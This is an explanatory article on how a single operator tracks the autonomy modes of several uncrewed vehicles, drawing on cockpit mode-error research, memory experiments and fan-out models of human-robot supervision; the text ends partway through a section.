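# How one operator keeps track of autonomy modes across many different uncrewed vehicles

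## Autonomy modes and what the operator must know about them

An uncrewed vehicle is an aircraft, ground vehicle or boat with nobody on board. Most can run in several autonomy modes, which differ in how the vehicle is controlled. For example, a person may steer the vehicle by hand, or it may follow a series of map points (waypoints) or choose its own route. When one person supervises several vehicles, each can be in a different mode, and each can change mode while the person is looking at another. Researchers use the term "mode awareness" for knowing which mode each vehicle is in and what it will do in that mode.

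Concern about mode errors began in airliner cockpits, where Sarter, in *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, dates the first reports to the late 1980s. The problem later arose in the armed forces because they wanted fewer people to run more machines. In *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a 2010 review for the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini expected future battles to involve hundreds of uncrewed vehicles of different types. They thought it desirable for a single operator to supervise several of them, on top of an already heavy workload. The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator programme is part of the same broad effort.

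### Supervisory control and levels of automation

The operator of such a team works by supervisory control. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, define this as monitoring a complex system and intermittently controlling it through an automated agent. The operator gives an instruction and can attend to something else while the vehicle spends seconds or minutes carrying it out. These gaps let one person look after several vehicles.

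The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into five roles, which Chen and colleagues summarise: planning what to do, teaching the machine to do it, monitoring the result, intervening when necessary, and learning from the outcome. Mode awareness matters most for monitoring and intervening. To tell whether an aircraft is behaving properly, an operator must know how it should behave in its present mode. The operator must also know the mode before intervening, because the same command can have different effects in different modes.

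Levels of automation describe how much of a task the machine does and how much say the operator keeps. The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. The levels are given here in a later version.

| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
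| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then reports as necessary |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, and disregards the person |

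Three of these levels recur in experiments with several vehicles. Cummings and Mitchell place manual control at level 1, management by consent at level 5 and management by exception at level 6. Under management by consent, the automation proposes an action and waits for approval, while under management by exception it acts unless the operator vetoes the action in time. In their simulation, one person supervised four aircraft attacking air defences, and one condition used management by exception. Up to 30 seconds before an aircraft armed or fired a weapon, a coloured box appeared beside its timeline, yellow for arming and red for firing. The aircraft went ahead unless the operator used the box to stop the action.

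Although levels 5 and 6 are adjacent on the scale, a vehicle at level 5 (consent) stays as it was if the operator does nothing, while one at level 6 (exception) acts. An operator who confuses the two will either hold up a vehicle that needed approval or let through an action that needed a veto. Levels 7 to 9 differ mainly in how much the vehicle reports to the operator about what it has done, so the operator may have little information for keeping track of its mode.

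A single autonomy level rarely describes a whole vehicle. Cummings and Mitchell describe the control of an uncrewed aircraft as nested loops. The innermost keeps it flying, the next steers it along a route, and the outermost manages the mission and the payload, such as a camera or a weapon. Each loop can have its own level. An aircraft might keep itself stable with no human help, ask permission before changing its route, and leave the camera entirely to the operator. Cummings and Mitchell criticised two earlier simulations by Heath Ruff and colleagues for using one general level for all the loops, which made it hard to tell which part of the operator's work the automation had reduced.

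*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* (Degani, Kirlik and Shafto, 1995) defines a mode more formally as a system's manner of behaviour. A human or machine controller supplies the input that moves the system from one mode to another. Each component is in exactly one mode at a time, but a complex machine has several components with separate sets of modes, so its status is a vector that lists the mode of each component. The machine's current mode is related to its level but distinct from it, because the level describes how the work is divided. Two modes at the same level can still send the vehicle to different places.

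### From the word processor to the cockpit

A mode error is an action, or a failure to act, that would have been right if the machine had been in the mode the operator assumed. Early research concerned simple devices such as word processors, where the same key does different things in different modes. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argued that this account of mode errors no longer fitted advanced automation. A word processor changes mode only when its user does something, so the user has to act to go wrong. An airliner's flight management system, the computer that can fly a programmed path from takeoff to landing, also changes mode when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude or is about to enter an unsafe condition, so a pilot can go wrong by doing nothing. Sarter and Woods therefore described mode awareness as the ability to track and anticipate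 what the automation does, which takes more than reading the current mode label.

Their main example is the 1990 crash of an airliner at Bangalore. The pilot had put the aircraft into a mode called open descent without realising it, and the crew found out 10 seconds before impact. In that mode the engines went to idle, the automation ignored the programmed altitude limits, and the aircraft held its speed by descending too steeply. A pilot could enter open descent in three ways, one of which was indirect. If the aircraft was already closing in on the selected altitude, choosing a lower one triggered the mode. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know the aircraft had come within 200 feet of the earlier altitude, expected no change of mode, and so had little reason to check the mode display.

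After an accident, people can still dispute what the pilot knew. Sarter and Woods also tested mode knowledge directly. They had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated mission with events designed to expose gaps in that knowledge, and questioned them during quiet periods and afterwards. During an aborted takeoff, 65 per cent were unaware that the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust, was in control. Only four of the 20 managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of those said he had just been following procedure. Some pilots could describe the active modes in the debriefing but had not used that knowledge when they needed it during the simulation.

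The percentages show that trained airline pilots can lose track of a single aircraft's modes while sitting at its controls. They don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary flying, because the sample was small and the scenario was deliberately difficult.

### Why operators confuse modes

Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, describe mode confusion as a discrepancy between the operator's mental model of the machine and the machine's actual state. According to *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, operators have a mental model of how the machine works and what state it is in, and they update it with feedback. The model may be wrong from the start because of poor training or a misleading manual, or it may become wrong later when feedback is missing or incorrect.

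Their paper applies a list of design faults that the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson and colleagues drew up. Four matter most here.

- **Indirect mode changes.** The automation changes mode without an explicit command from the operator. Rodriguez and colleagues modelled an airliner descending too fast. At a set point the software levels the aircraft off and enters an overspeed mode, then resumes the descent once the speed has dropped to three knots below the limit. The pilot has commanded neither change.
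- **Inconsistent behaviour.** Similar situations call for different responses. In the same modelled system, a message to add drag requires the pilot to extend the speed brakes, while a message to reduce drag requires nothing, since the software will add thrust if the speed keeps falling.
- **Misread displays.** Sarter and Woods describe a cockpit in which pilots entered a vertical speed or a descent angle through one display. A descent of 2,500 feet per minute and one of 2.5 degrees looked almost alike, so the pilot had to check a separate indication to know which was active.
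- **Weak feedback.** In the overspeed example, a speed warning appears and later disappears, but the panel that announces flight modes never changes. The pilot can see that something has happened without being able to see that the mode has.

The aircraft in these models is partly invented. Rodriguez and colleagues worked from a pilot's guide to the MD-11 airliner and filled in what they did not know, so their examples show how a fault would work but are not evidence that the real aircraft had it. But looking back over twenty years of cockpit research, Sarter also names poor feedback and inaccurate mental models among the main contributors to mode errors, and *System Theoretic Process Analysis for Identification of Sources of Mode Confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) still traces mode confusion to inaccurate mental models.

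Remote operation probably makes the feedback problem worse. Sarter and Woods noted that newer cockpits had removed or reduced cues such as moving throttles and engine noise. The operator of an uncrewed vehicle never had most of these cues and depends on what the control station displays.

### Three things to know, and how they relate to situation awareness

Degani and colleagues trace mode problems to difficulty identifying the current mode, understanding how the system behaves in it, and predicting what the next transition will bring. An operator must know all of this about every vehicle, including what could change its mode. The cockpit study found gaps in pilots' knowledge in all three areas. Most pilots missed that the autothrottle was in control. About half did not know how the flight management system would behave after losing the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway.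 Only five of the 20 knew when to expect the indication that the go-around mode, used to abandon a landing, had become available.

Mode awareness is part of situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley summed up as knowing what is going on around you. Wang and Pinto describe the three levels of Endsley's model: perception of what is there, comprehension of what it means, and projection of what will happen next. For a vehicle's mode, an operator would notice the word "waypoint" on the screen, understand that the vehicle will follow the plotted points, and foresee that a low battery will soon stop it. Wang and Pinto also report that some critics regard situation awareness as a "folk" notion with little science behind it, while its defenders point to a large body of experiments.

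A general score for situation awareness in those experiments may reveal little about mode awareness. An operator can know where every vehicle and hazard is and still be wrong about which vehicle is waiting for approval. *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation* (Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 103 papers and found that researchers assessed mode awareness through performance, eye movements, interviews and questionnaires, mostly in simulators or laboratories. Each method has limits. Eye tracking shows that someone looked at a mode label but not how they understood it, and self-ratings are a poor guide to errors the person has not noticed. Asking the operator which mode a vehicle is in, and checking the answer against the actual mode, is more direct.

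### From one aircraft to a team

An airliner already has many modes spread over several displays, so the vector that Degani and colleagues describe can be long even for a single machine. But all its entries describe one aircraft in one place on one flight path. The operator of several uncrewed vehicles has a separate vector for each. The team is heterogeneous if its vehicles differ in type, ability or autonomy mode. The operator, the vehicle or software that supervises the whole team can start a mode transition, which is any change in a vehicle's autonomy mode. The transition may have no visible effect on the other vehicles. Designers call automation adaptable when the operator changes its level and adaptive when the system does so by its own rule.

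Mode labels are of limited help to the operator. Dönmez Özkan and colleagues found no common terminology for modes. Car displays use words such as "assist" and "auto", aircraft displays use "autopilot", and robot displays use "inspection", "supervised" or "supervisory". On a team of vehicles from several manufacturers, two vehicles could show the same word and behave differently.

For example, one operator might be searching a flooded valley with two aircraft (Aircraft 1 and Aircraft 2) and a ground vehicle that carries supplies. Each vehicle has the same three modes.

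| Mode | What the vehicle does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Responds to the operator's steering | An aircraft circles; the ground vehicle stops |
| Waypoint | Follows the operator's plotted points and proposes any change of route (management by consent) | It keeps to the old route, or holds position if that is blocked |
| Self-routing | Chooses its own route to a goal and displays any new route for 20 seconds (management by exception) | It takes the new route |

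Some mode changes happen without a command. When its battery runs low, an aircraft in waypoint mode switches to self-routing and heads for base. The ground vehicle switches from self-routing to manual when it can't find a way forward.

Three vehicles with three modes each can be in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 different combinations, but the operator only has to remember each vehicle's current mode. Each vehicle can switch to either of two other modes, so the operator has six possible changes to watch for, compared with two for a single vehicle. If any one of these happens, the operator is wrong about that vehicle's mode until they notice the change.

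Suppose Aircraft 2 is in waypoint mode and its battery runs low while the operator is dealing with the ground vehicle. The aircraft changes to self-routing and displays a route home that crosses airspace reserved for a rescue helicopter. The operator notices the route, assumes the aircraft will wait for approval, and comes back to it a minute later. By then it has been flying the new route for 40 seconds. Not responding would have been safe in waypoint mode, so this is a mode error by omission. A similar error with the ground vehicle can be harder to notice. If the vehicle has dropped to manual while the operator still believes it is choosing its own route, it stays where it stopped, with its supplies undelivered, until someone checks on it.

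The helicopter incident could have come from any of three gaps in knowledge. The operator may not have noticed that Aircraft 2 had changed mode, may have noticed but forgotten that a self-routing aircraft's route can be vetoed only within 20 seconds, or may never have known that a low battery triggers the change. A more conspicuous mode label would help with the first gap but do little for the other two. An experiment that recorded only the intrusion into the helicopter's airspace would not show which gap caused it.

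## How knowledge of each vehicle's mode goes out of date

An operator may see a vehicle change mode but later recall the old mode by mistake, or may be looking elsewhere when the vehicle changes. Psychologists have studied mistaken recall since about 1960 by having people follow several changing values and answer questions about them. How often a vehicle changes mode unseen depends largely on how long it goes unchecked, and a short calculation gives a rough estimate of how quickly this problem grows with the number of vehicles.

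### Experiments on keeping track

In the keeping-track task, a person receives a stream of updates, each of which gives an object a new value. The experimenter occasionally interrupts to ask for one object's current value. Schoppek (2000), in *Memory for Continually Changing Information*, traces the task to a 1960 experiment by Yntema and Mueser. He gives the example of an airline pilot, who must know the aircraft's altitude, speed and course as well as the modes of its flight management system. The experiments did not involve autonomy modes, but they tested the kind of knowledge that mode awareness requires, because they asked people directly for the current state of each object rather than only measuring performance on a wider task.

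Yntema and Mueser found that memory was worse when people tracked the same attribute across many objects than when they tracked several different attributes of one object. The usual explanation is interference, since people easily mix up values of the same kind.

In a 1963 paper, *Keeping track of several things at once*, Yntema drew rules for designers from a series of such experiments. Each variable should have its own exclusive set of possible states, no variable should change more often than necessary, and a few variables with many possible states are preferable to many variables with few. Yntema found that people's capacity for random information was low. It did not help them much if a single variable changed in a regular way over time, but orderly relations among the present states of different variables could help a great deal, at least in the extreme cases he considered.

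Yntema's rule favors fewer variables, so an operator should find it easier to keep track of three vehicles with 27 modes each than nine vehicles with three modes each, even though both teams have 19,683 possible combinations of modes. The rule applies only to recalling each vehicle's current mode. The operator would also have to learn what all 27 modes do, and the airline pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator had trouble with that on a single aircraft.

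Yntema and Mueser's comparison was flawed because it varied the number of objects together with whether the values all belonged to one attribute. Venturino separated these two factors in a 1997 experiment with 100 people, which Schoppek describes in detail. Participants tracked two, four or six values for imaginary fire engines, such as the number of firefighters on a pumper or the location of a tanker. A new value arrived every seven seconds, and each block of 75 to 105 updates contained 15 questions at random points.

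Whether the values shared an attribute accounted for 15 per cent of the variance in correct answers, while the number of fire engines accounted for only 1 per cent. Accuracy fell as people had more values to remember, and it fell much faster when all the values belonged to the same attribute. It fell fastest when several engines each had a value of that one attribute. An operator whose vehicles all use the same list of modes has much the same task, because mode is a single attribute with a value for each vehicle.

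In 44 per cent of the wrong answers, people gave the previous value instead of the current one. These outdated answers took 4.58 seconds on average, compared with 5.30 seconds for other wrong answers, which suggests that people were remembering the previous value and not guessing. An operator who makes the same mistake will believe that a vehicle is still in its previous mode, despite having seen it change.

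Venturino thought people might have a separate, smaller memory capacity for changing information. Schoppek showed that ordinary forgetting and interference could explain Venturino's results without a separate capacity. In his model, each update leaves its own memory trace, which fades. The odds of retrieving a trace are 2k/√L, where k is the number of times the person has rehearsed it and L is its age in seconds. The model fitted Venturino's data best with k = 12. With that value, a trace 49 seconds old has odds of 24/7, or about a 77 per cent chance of retrieval.

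When n current values share an attribute, the model multiplies that chance by 1/n + 1/2. This makes no difference for two values, but for six it cuts the chance by a third, from 77 to about 52 per cent.

The model accounted for 89 per cent of the variance in Venturino's twelve average scores with only these two adjustable numbers (the rehearsals and the constant 1/2). However, Schoppek fitted it to results he already had, and he assumed that only current values interfere with one another. He left open what happens to the traces of outdated values, which matter a lot here because the previous value was a common wrong answer.

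### Is three the limit?

In *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, Moray (1980) concluded that running memory, which stores the latest items in a continuing stream, can hold three at most. Some of his evidence came from experiments in which people watched lights turn on and off and had to name the current light, the one before it, or the one before that. People found it almost impossible to name the light from two steps back. This result doesn't translate directly into a number of vehicles, because an operator rarely needs to know what mode a vehicle was in two changes ago.

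Stein and Garland (1993), in *Air Traffic Controller Working Memory*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, also give a limit of about three items, but note that air traffic controllers often exceed it. They suggest the limit may come from the experiments, in which people passively watched random, meaningless information. Controllers work with meaningful information and act on their displays, which may help them remember it. If that is right, operators should be better at remembering a mode they selected than one the vehicle selected itself. Stein and Garland also cautioned that nobody had studied whether Yntema's recommendations were useful in air traffic control.

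Psychologists still use a task derived from Yntema's as a general test of memory. In the version Borchert describes, people watch a sequence of 15 words from six categories and mentally update the state of the categories they have been told to follow. The names of those categories stay on the screen throughout. This task, like the one with the fire engines, is very different from work at a control station, so the evidence on memory for vehicle modes remains indirect.

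### Shared and separate mode names

In the flooded-valley example, the aircraft and the ground vehicle all have modes called manual, waypoint and self-routing. An operator who remembers that a vehicle is in self-routing still has to remember which one. If the ground vehicle's modes were called "drive", "track" and "pathfind" instead, "pathfind" could refer only to the ground vehicle, which would follow Yntema's rule about exclusive states.

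Separate mode names require the operator to learn more words and remember that "pathfind" and "self-routing" mean nearly the same thing. A common vocabulary would make each mode easier to understand but might make it harder to remember which mode each vehicle was in.

It is also unclear how much new names alone would help. In Venturino's easier condition, the values described different things, such as a location and a number of firefighters. But an operator might remember both "pathfind" and "self-routing" as "choosing its own route", and the interference would then return.

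Screen position may be a better way to distinguish the vehicles. Schoppek cites a 1999 experiment by Hess, Detweiler and Ellis in which many objects shared one attribute, but the usual interference disappeared because values were consistently tied to places on the display. Moray cites work by Monty in which people kept track of variables less well when more than one appeared in the same position. So vehicles might be able to share mode names safely if each one's mode always appears in its own place, although none of these experiments used vehicles.

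### How quickly unseen changes build up

People in the keeping-track experiments were shown every change, but operators of several vehicles aren't, because they can attend closely to only one or two at a time. Moray considered "book keeping" the most important memory problem in supervisory control. By this he meant remembering the order in which the operator checked the displays, or at least how long ago they checked each one. *The Predictive utility of the model of multiple identity tracking*, a thesis on air traffic control, tests a related idea about moving objects. In its model, people can take in the locations of four or five objects at once but must identify them one at a time. While they identify one, their error about where each of the others is grows with that object's speed and with the time since they last updated their knowledge of it.

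The chance that a vehicle's mode has changed rises with time, even though the mode doesn't drift gradually as the vehicle's position does. The following illustrative calculation, which is not from any study, shows how this adds up across a team.

One operator supervises N vehicles and checks them in a fixed order. Each check takes d seconds, including any time spent switching attention, and the operator learns the vehicle's mode at the end of it. Each vehicle changes mode at random, at a steady average rate r, so the chance that it has not changed in the t seconds since its last check is exp(−rt).

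Just after a check, the operator's knowledge of that vehicle is zero seconds old. Their knowledge of the vehicle before it is d seconds old, the one before that 2d, and so on up to (N − 1)d. These ages add up to dN(N − 1)/2. Because the vehicles change independently, their separate chances multiply, and the chance that no vehicle has changed since the operator last saw it is:

exp(−r d N(N − 1)/2)

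Suppose each vehicle changes mode once every ten minutes on average and each check takes 30 seconds. Both are round numbers chosen for the example.

| Vehicles | Age of the oldest check | Chance that no vehicle has changed since its last check | Average number of vehicles that have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 minute | 86% | 0.1 |
| 6 | 2.5 minutes | 47% | 0.7 |
| 12 | 5.5 minutes | 4% | 2.7 |

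The exponent grows roughly with the square of N because each extra vehicle adds a mode that can go out of date and lengthens the round, so every other vehicle waits longer for its next check. Counting pairs of vehicles gives the same answer. In each pair, the operator checked one vehicle more recently, and that check added d seconds to the age of what they knew about the other. Six vehicles make 15 pairs and twelve make 66, so doubling the team makes the exponent more than four times as large.

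The operator has a 4 per cent chance of being right about all twelve vehicles at once. On average they are still right about nine, but they have no way of telling which nine. To bring the chance of being right about all twelve back up to 47 per cent, they would have to cut each check to less than seven seconds.

These figures are also the highest in the cycle, because they apply just after the operator has learned a vehicle's mode. Thirty seconds later, just before the operator learns another vehicle's mode, the figure for six vehicles has dropped from 47 to 35 per cent.

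### What happens when the assumptions change

The calculation assumes no alerts. If the operator reliably learned of half of all mode changes from alerts, the rate of unseen changes would halve. The chance of being up to date on every vehicle would rise from 47 to 69 per cent for six vehicles, and from 4 to 19 per cent for twelve. Alerts that covered nine changes in ten would raise the chance for twelve vehicles to 72 per cent. Operators can miss alerts, so the real benefit would be smaller.

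The calculation also assumes that the operator notices the mode at every check. An operator who is looking at a vehicle's camera picture may miss its mode, and must then rely on what they learned a full round earlier. If one check in five misses the mode, the figure for six vehicles falls from 47 to 32 per cent. Forgetting would lower it further, since the calculation assumes that the operator remembers every mode they have seen.

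Emergencies can leave the operator's knowledge more out of date than an occasional failed check does. Moray noted that when one source needs attention, the operator must remember where to rejoin the checking sequence, and may otherwise leave some sources unchecked for a very long time. Even an operator who rejoins it correctly falls behind. If one of the six vehicles takes three minutes instead of 30 seconds, the operator has only a 14 per cent chance of being up to date on all six at the end of that time.

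The calculation is slightly too pessimistic because it ignores the chance that a vehicle leaves a mode and returns to it before the next check. The operator then knows the vehicle's current mode but has missed what it did in between. If each vehicle has three modes and is equally likely to move to either of the other two, allowing for returns raises the figure from 47 to 49 per cent for six vehicles and from 4 to 5 per cent for twelve.

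The assumption that vehicles change mode independently has a much larger effect. Jamming can cut several radio links together, and a storm can send every aircraft home. In the most extreme case, every vehicle changes mode whenever a shared event occurs, which happens once every ten minutes on average. The operator is then up to date on the whole team as long as no event has occurred since the oldest check. The chance of that is exp(−rd(N − 1)), or 78 per cent for six vehicles and 58 per cent for twelve. The exponent grows in proportion to the number of vehicles, rather than to its square as it does when changes are independent.

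The average number of vehicles that have changed mode unseen is the same as before, because each vehicle changes just as often, but the errors now cluster. When the operator of six vehicles is out of date on at least one, they are out of date on an average of 1.3 if the changes are independent and 3.1 if they are shared. For twelve vehicles, the averages are 2.9 and 6.5. Without an alert, the operator needs three minutes to check six vehicles after a shared event and six minutes to check twelve, probably while also dealing with the jamming or the storm.

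Shared causes may also add to the independent mode changes instead of replacing them. If six vehicles each change mode independently once every ten minutes on average, and a shared event that changes all six happens equally often, the operator's chance of knowing every vehicle's current mode drops to 37 per cent.

An operator who understands the shared cause can do better than this. Moray contrasted the independent variables of laboratory experiments with the closely coupled parts of real systems, where someone who knows about one part usually knows something about its neighbours. If the operator in the valley finds Aircraft 1 flying home because of jamming, they can suspect that Aircraft 2 is doing the same and check it next. This fits Yntema's finding that orderly relations among the present states of different variables help people keep track of them.

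Moray added that closely coupled parts may still follow different control laws, and a heterogeneous team is an example. Jamming might switch both aircraft to self-routing and the ground vehicle to manual. The aircraft would then fly home while the ground vehicle stopped in place. An operator who saw the aircraft turn back could infer the ground vehicle's mode only if they already knew how it responds to a lost link.

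## How long each vehicle can be left alone: neglect tolerance and fan-out

An operator who checks every vehicle equally often will spend too long on some and too little on others. A vehicle under manual control needs attention almost constantly, while one that chooses its own route may run for several minutes without it. In the early 2000s, researchers at Brigham Young University used these differences to estimate how many vehicles one person can handle. Their models assign each autonomy mode its own timings, so when a vehicle changes mode, the time until it next needs the operator changes too.

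### Neglect time and interaction time

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define neglect time as the expected time an operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. They define interaction time as how long the operator must then attend to the robot to restore it to peak performance, though any acceptable level would work equally well. They call the pair of times the robot's neglect tolerance.

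Two years earlier, Olsen and Goodrich had illustrated neglect time in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* with a simple robot that travels in whatever direction the operator gives it and stops when it meets a tree or a rock. On any one leg, the robot is fully effective until it stops, and then not effective at all. Because the obstacles lie at different distances, its average effectiveness over many legs declines gradually after the operator looks away. The neglect time is how long this average takes to fall to the threshold.

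Neglect time depends on the surroundings and the threshold as well as on the robot. More obstacles shorten it. A lower threshold lengthens it but worsens average performance. Slowing the robot down also lengthens it, because the robot takes longer to reach an obstacle, so a longer neglect time doesn't always mean a better robot. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might run alone for a long time, but writing the instructions would take so much effort that the operator would gain nothing.

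### The fan-out equation

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one operator can handle effectively. To derive it, suppose that a robot has neglect time NT and interaction time IT. A full cycle lasts NT + IT, and the operator is busy with the robot for IT of that. Olsen and Goodrich call the fraction IT/(NT + IT) the robot's attention demand. If every robot takes the same fraction of the operator's time, the number that fits is one divided by that fraction:

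fan-out = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

The ratio NT/IT is the number of other robots the operator can serve while the first runs alone, and the 1 adds the first robot. With a neglect time of 120 seconds and an interaction time of 20 seconds, the operator can serve six others, which makes seven in all. If a different mode cut the same robots' neglect time to 25 seconds, the equation would give 2.25, so the operator could handle only two.

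*Plan or not* (2014), a study of remote search and rescue, gives a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. These correspond to attention demands of about 43 and 60 per cent. The robot that could plan took up much less of the operator's time, but still too much for one person to handle three of them.

### Measuring the two times with a second task

How long an operator could ignore a robot is hard to measure if they keep glancing at it, so Crandall and colleagues gave people something else to do. Forty students with no experience of the robots guided simulated ones through mazes. They could work with a robot for as long as they liked, then clicked a button to leave it. The computer then locked them out of that robot for a randomly chosen time, during which they guided a second robot or did two-digit arithmetic.

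The researchers scored a robot's performance at each moment by dividing its progress towards the goal by the progress it would have made at top speed along the shortest route. They varied the length of the lockout to see how far performance fell with neglect. They also measured how long performance took to recover after the student returned, including a delay while the student worked out what was going on. This delay is part of the switch cost of moving attention between robots.

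One experiment compared three control modes. In the first, a student steered with a joystick while the robot avoided obstacles. In the second, the student told the robot what to do at the next intersection. In the third, the robot followed a series of waypoints. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot following waypoints was still performing at about 40 per cent of its capacity, while robots in the other two modes were at or near zero.

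Eight more students repeated the comparison between intersection commands and waypoints with a real robot in a condemned building, playing Tetris as the second task. The robot again tolerated neglect better with waypoints, but its peak performance was lower than with intersection commands. Its estimate of its position was not always exact, so it sometimes put the waypoints in the wrong place. A designer therefore had to choose between higher peak performance and more free time for the operator.

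Both experiments measured performance, so they show how long a robot in a known mode can go without help. They did not test whether an operator would remember the mode.

### How Olsen and Wood tested the equation

In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tested a slightly different version of the equation. They had first tried to measure neglect time by putting a robot in a random place, giving it a random goal and timing it until it stopped making progress. The times were consistently too long. Videotapes showed that people redirected robots before the robots wandered into dead ends, and gave them short, easy goals because they didn't trust the robots to sort out small problems.

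Olsen and Wood replaced neglect time with activity time, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Their equation was fan-out = activity time/interaction time. A robot may be moving during part of the interaction, so they related the two measures by:

activity time = O × IT + NT

Here O is the fraction of the interaction during which the robot is active. A car is moving nearly all the time its driver is steering, so O is close to 1, and dividing by IT gives a fan-out of NT/IT + 1, as before. A factory robot stands idle while someone sets it up, so O is 0 and fan-out is NT/IT. The added 1 hardly matters when neglect times are long, but for a robot that needs attention every few seconds it can raise fan-out from one vehicle to two.

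Olsen and Wood tested the equation with simulated robots searching mazes. The simplest type stopped at any obstacle, another bounced off and kept trying to get closer to its goal, and the most capable planned a path around whatever it could sense nearby. All had the same controls. In early trials some paid participants made little effort, so they turned the sessions into races with cash prizes. Eight people at a time ran eight races each, with 18 robots available and ten targets to find.

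Olsen and Wood gave people more robots than they could use, which let them measure fan-out as the average number of robots active at once. They couldn't measure interaction time directly, because people spend much of it thinking, so they divided activity time by fan-out and called the result interaction effort. If the equation was right, interaction effort should have been the same for every type of robot, since the controls were the same.

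| Type of robot | Obstacle density | Fan-out | Activity time | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 35% | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 35% | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Plans a path | 35% | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| Stops at obstacles | 22% | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 22% | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| Plans a path | 22% | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

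Within each set of races, fan-out varied more than threefold between robot types, but interaction effort did not differ significantly. With fewer obstacles, the planning robots' fan-out rose from about five to nine.

This is weaker support than it looks. Fan-out, the average number of active robots, must equal the rate at which the operator gives commands multiplied by the average time a robot stays active after each one. Dividing activity time by fan-out therefore gives the average time between commands, and the steady figures mean that people gave commands at much the same rate whichever robots they had. The equation predicts this for an operator who is always busy and spends a fixed time on each interaction, but the figures aren't an independent measurement of that time.

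The equation also failed in some cases. When Olsen and Wood used a smaller display that made people scroll around the maze, interaction effort rose by 46 per cent for the simplest robots and about 25 per cent for the others. Fan-out for the simplest robots was then only 1.12. People were fully occupied giving one robot command after command with little planning, which changed the nature of the work.

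In another set of races, Olsen and Wood made the bouncing robots five times as fast. Fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62, as expected, but interaction effort also fell, from 3.51 to 2.53. Olsen and Wood suggest that with fewer robots active, people spent less time monitoring them and recalling what each was doing. If so, interaction time grows with the size of the team, and a fan-out estimate based on interaction time with one robot will be too high. All the robots in a race were the same type, so these experiments did not include the work of remembering which robot was in which mode.

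### Teams with different modes

The basic equation applies only to identical vehicles. Crandall and colleagues extended it to mixed teams, in which each robot has its own neglect time and interaction time. A team is feasible if each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to interact with all the others. For every robot i:

NTᵢ ≥ the sum of the interaction times of all the other robots

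If all N robots are identical, this becomes NT ≥ (N − 1) × IT, which rearranges to the fan-out equation, N ≤ NT/IT + 1.

Suppose an operator supervises two aircraft, A and B, and a ground vehicle, C. Each aircraft has a neglect time of 120 seconds and an interaction time of 20 seconds. For C, the times are 60 and 15 seconds.

| Vehicle | Neglect time | Time needed for the other two | Long enough? |
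|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 s | 20 + 15 = 35 s | Yes |
| B | 120 s | 20 + 15 = 35 s | Yes |
| C | 60 s | 20 + 20 = 40 s | Yes |

The team is feasible because the operator can visit A, B and C in turn and still have up to 20 seconds to spare in each round before C needs attention again.

Now suppose that A loses its satellite signal and drops to a mode with a neglect time of 25 seconds, while its interaction time stays at 20 seconds. B and C together take 35 seconds, longer than A can be left alone, so the team fails the test. The operator can no longer visit the three vehicles in turn and keep all of them working acceptably, even though B and C have not changed.

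The condition assumes one visit to each vehicle per round, but the operator could still manage this team by visiting A twice, in the order A, B, A, C. A would then wait no more than 20 seconds, B 55 seconds and C exactly 60. The operator would have no spare time, and if a visit to B overran by one second, C would fall below its threshold.

Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, had used a looser test that allows for such schedules, requiring only that the robots' attention demands add up to no more than 100 per cent. When A changes mode, the team's total demand rises from 49 to 79 per cent, so the team remains feasible by this test. The test shows whether the operator has enough time in total, but not whether the visits can fall at the right moments. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, a thesis that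 uses mathematics and simulation, also found that the order of service matters. It found that the largest manageable team depends on the scheduling rule and on how much the two times vary, and is never smaller than fan-out.

A mode change in one vehicle affects when the operator should visit all three, but the A, B, A, C schedule helps only an operator who knows that A has changed mode. An operator who doesn't know will keep visiting the vehicles in turn and, even without pausing, will return to A after 35 seconds, 10 seconds too late. If they use their 20 spare seconds to talk on the radio, as they safely could before the mode change, A will go unattended for 55 seconds and be below its threshold for the last 30. The delay will recur every round until the operator notices.

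### A test with three robots

Crandall and his colleagues tested their predictions on teams with mixed modes. They first had 13 people guide robots in each of two modes, and measured neglect and interaction times as before. In region-of-interest mode, the operator marked a destination and the robot planned its own way there. In the other mode, the operator clicked what the robot should do at the next intersection. *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007) describes this as a form of teleoperation, although the operator did not steer continuously.

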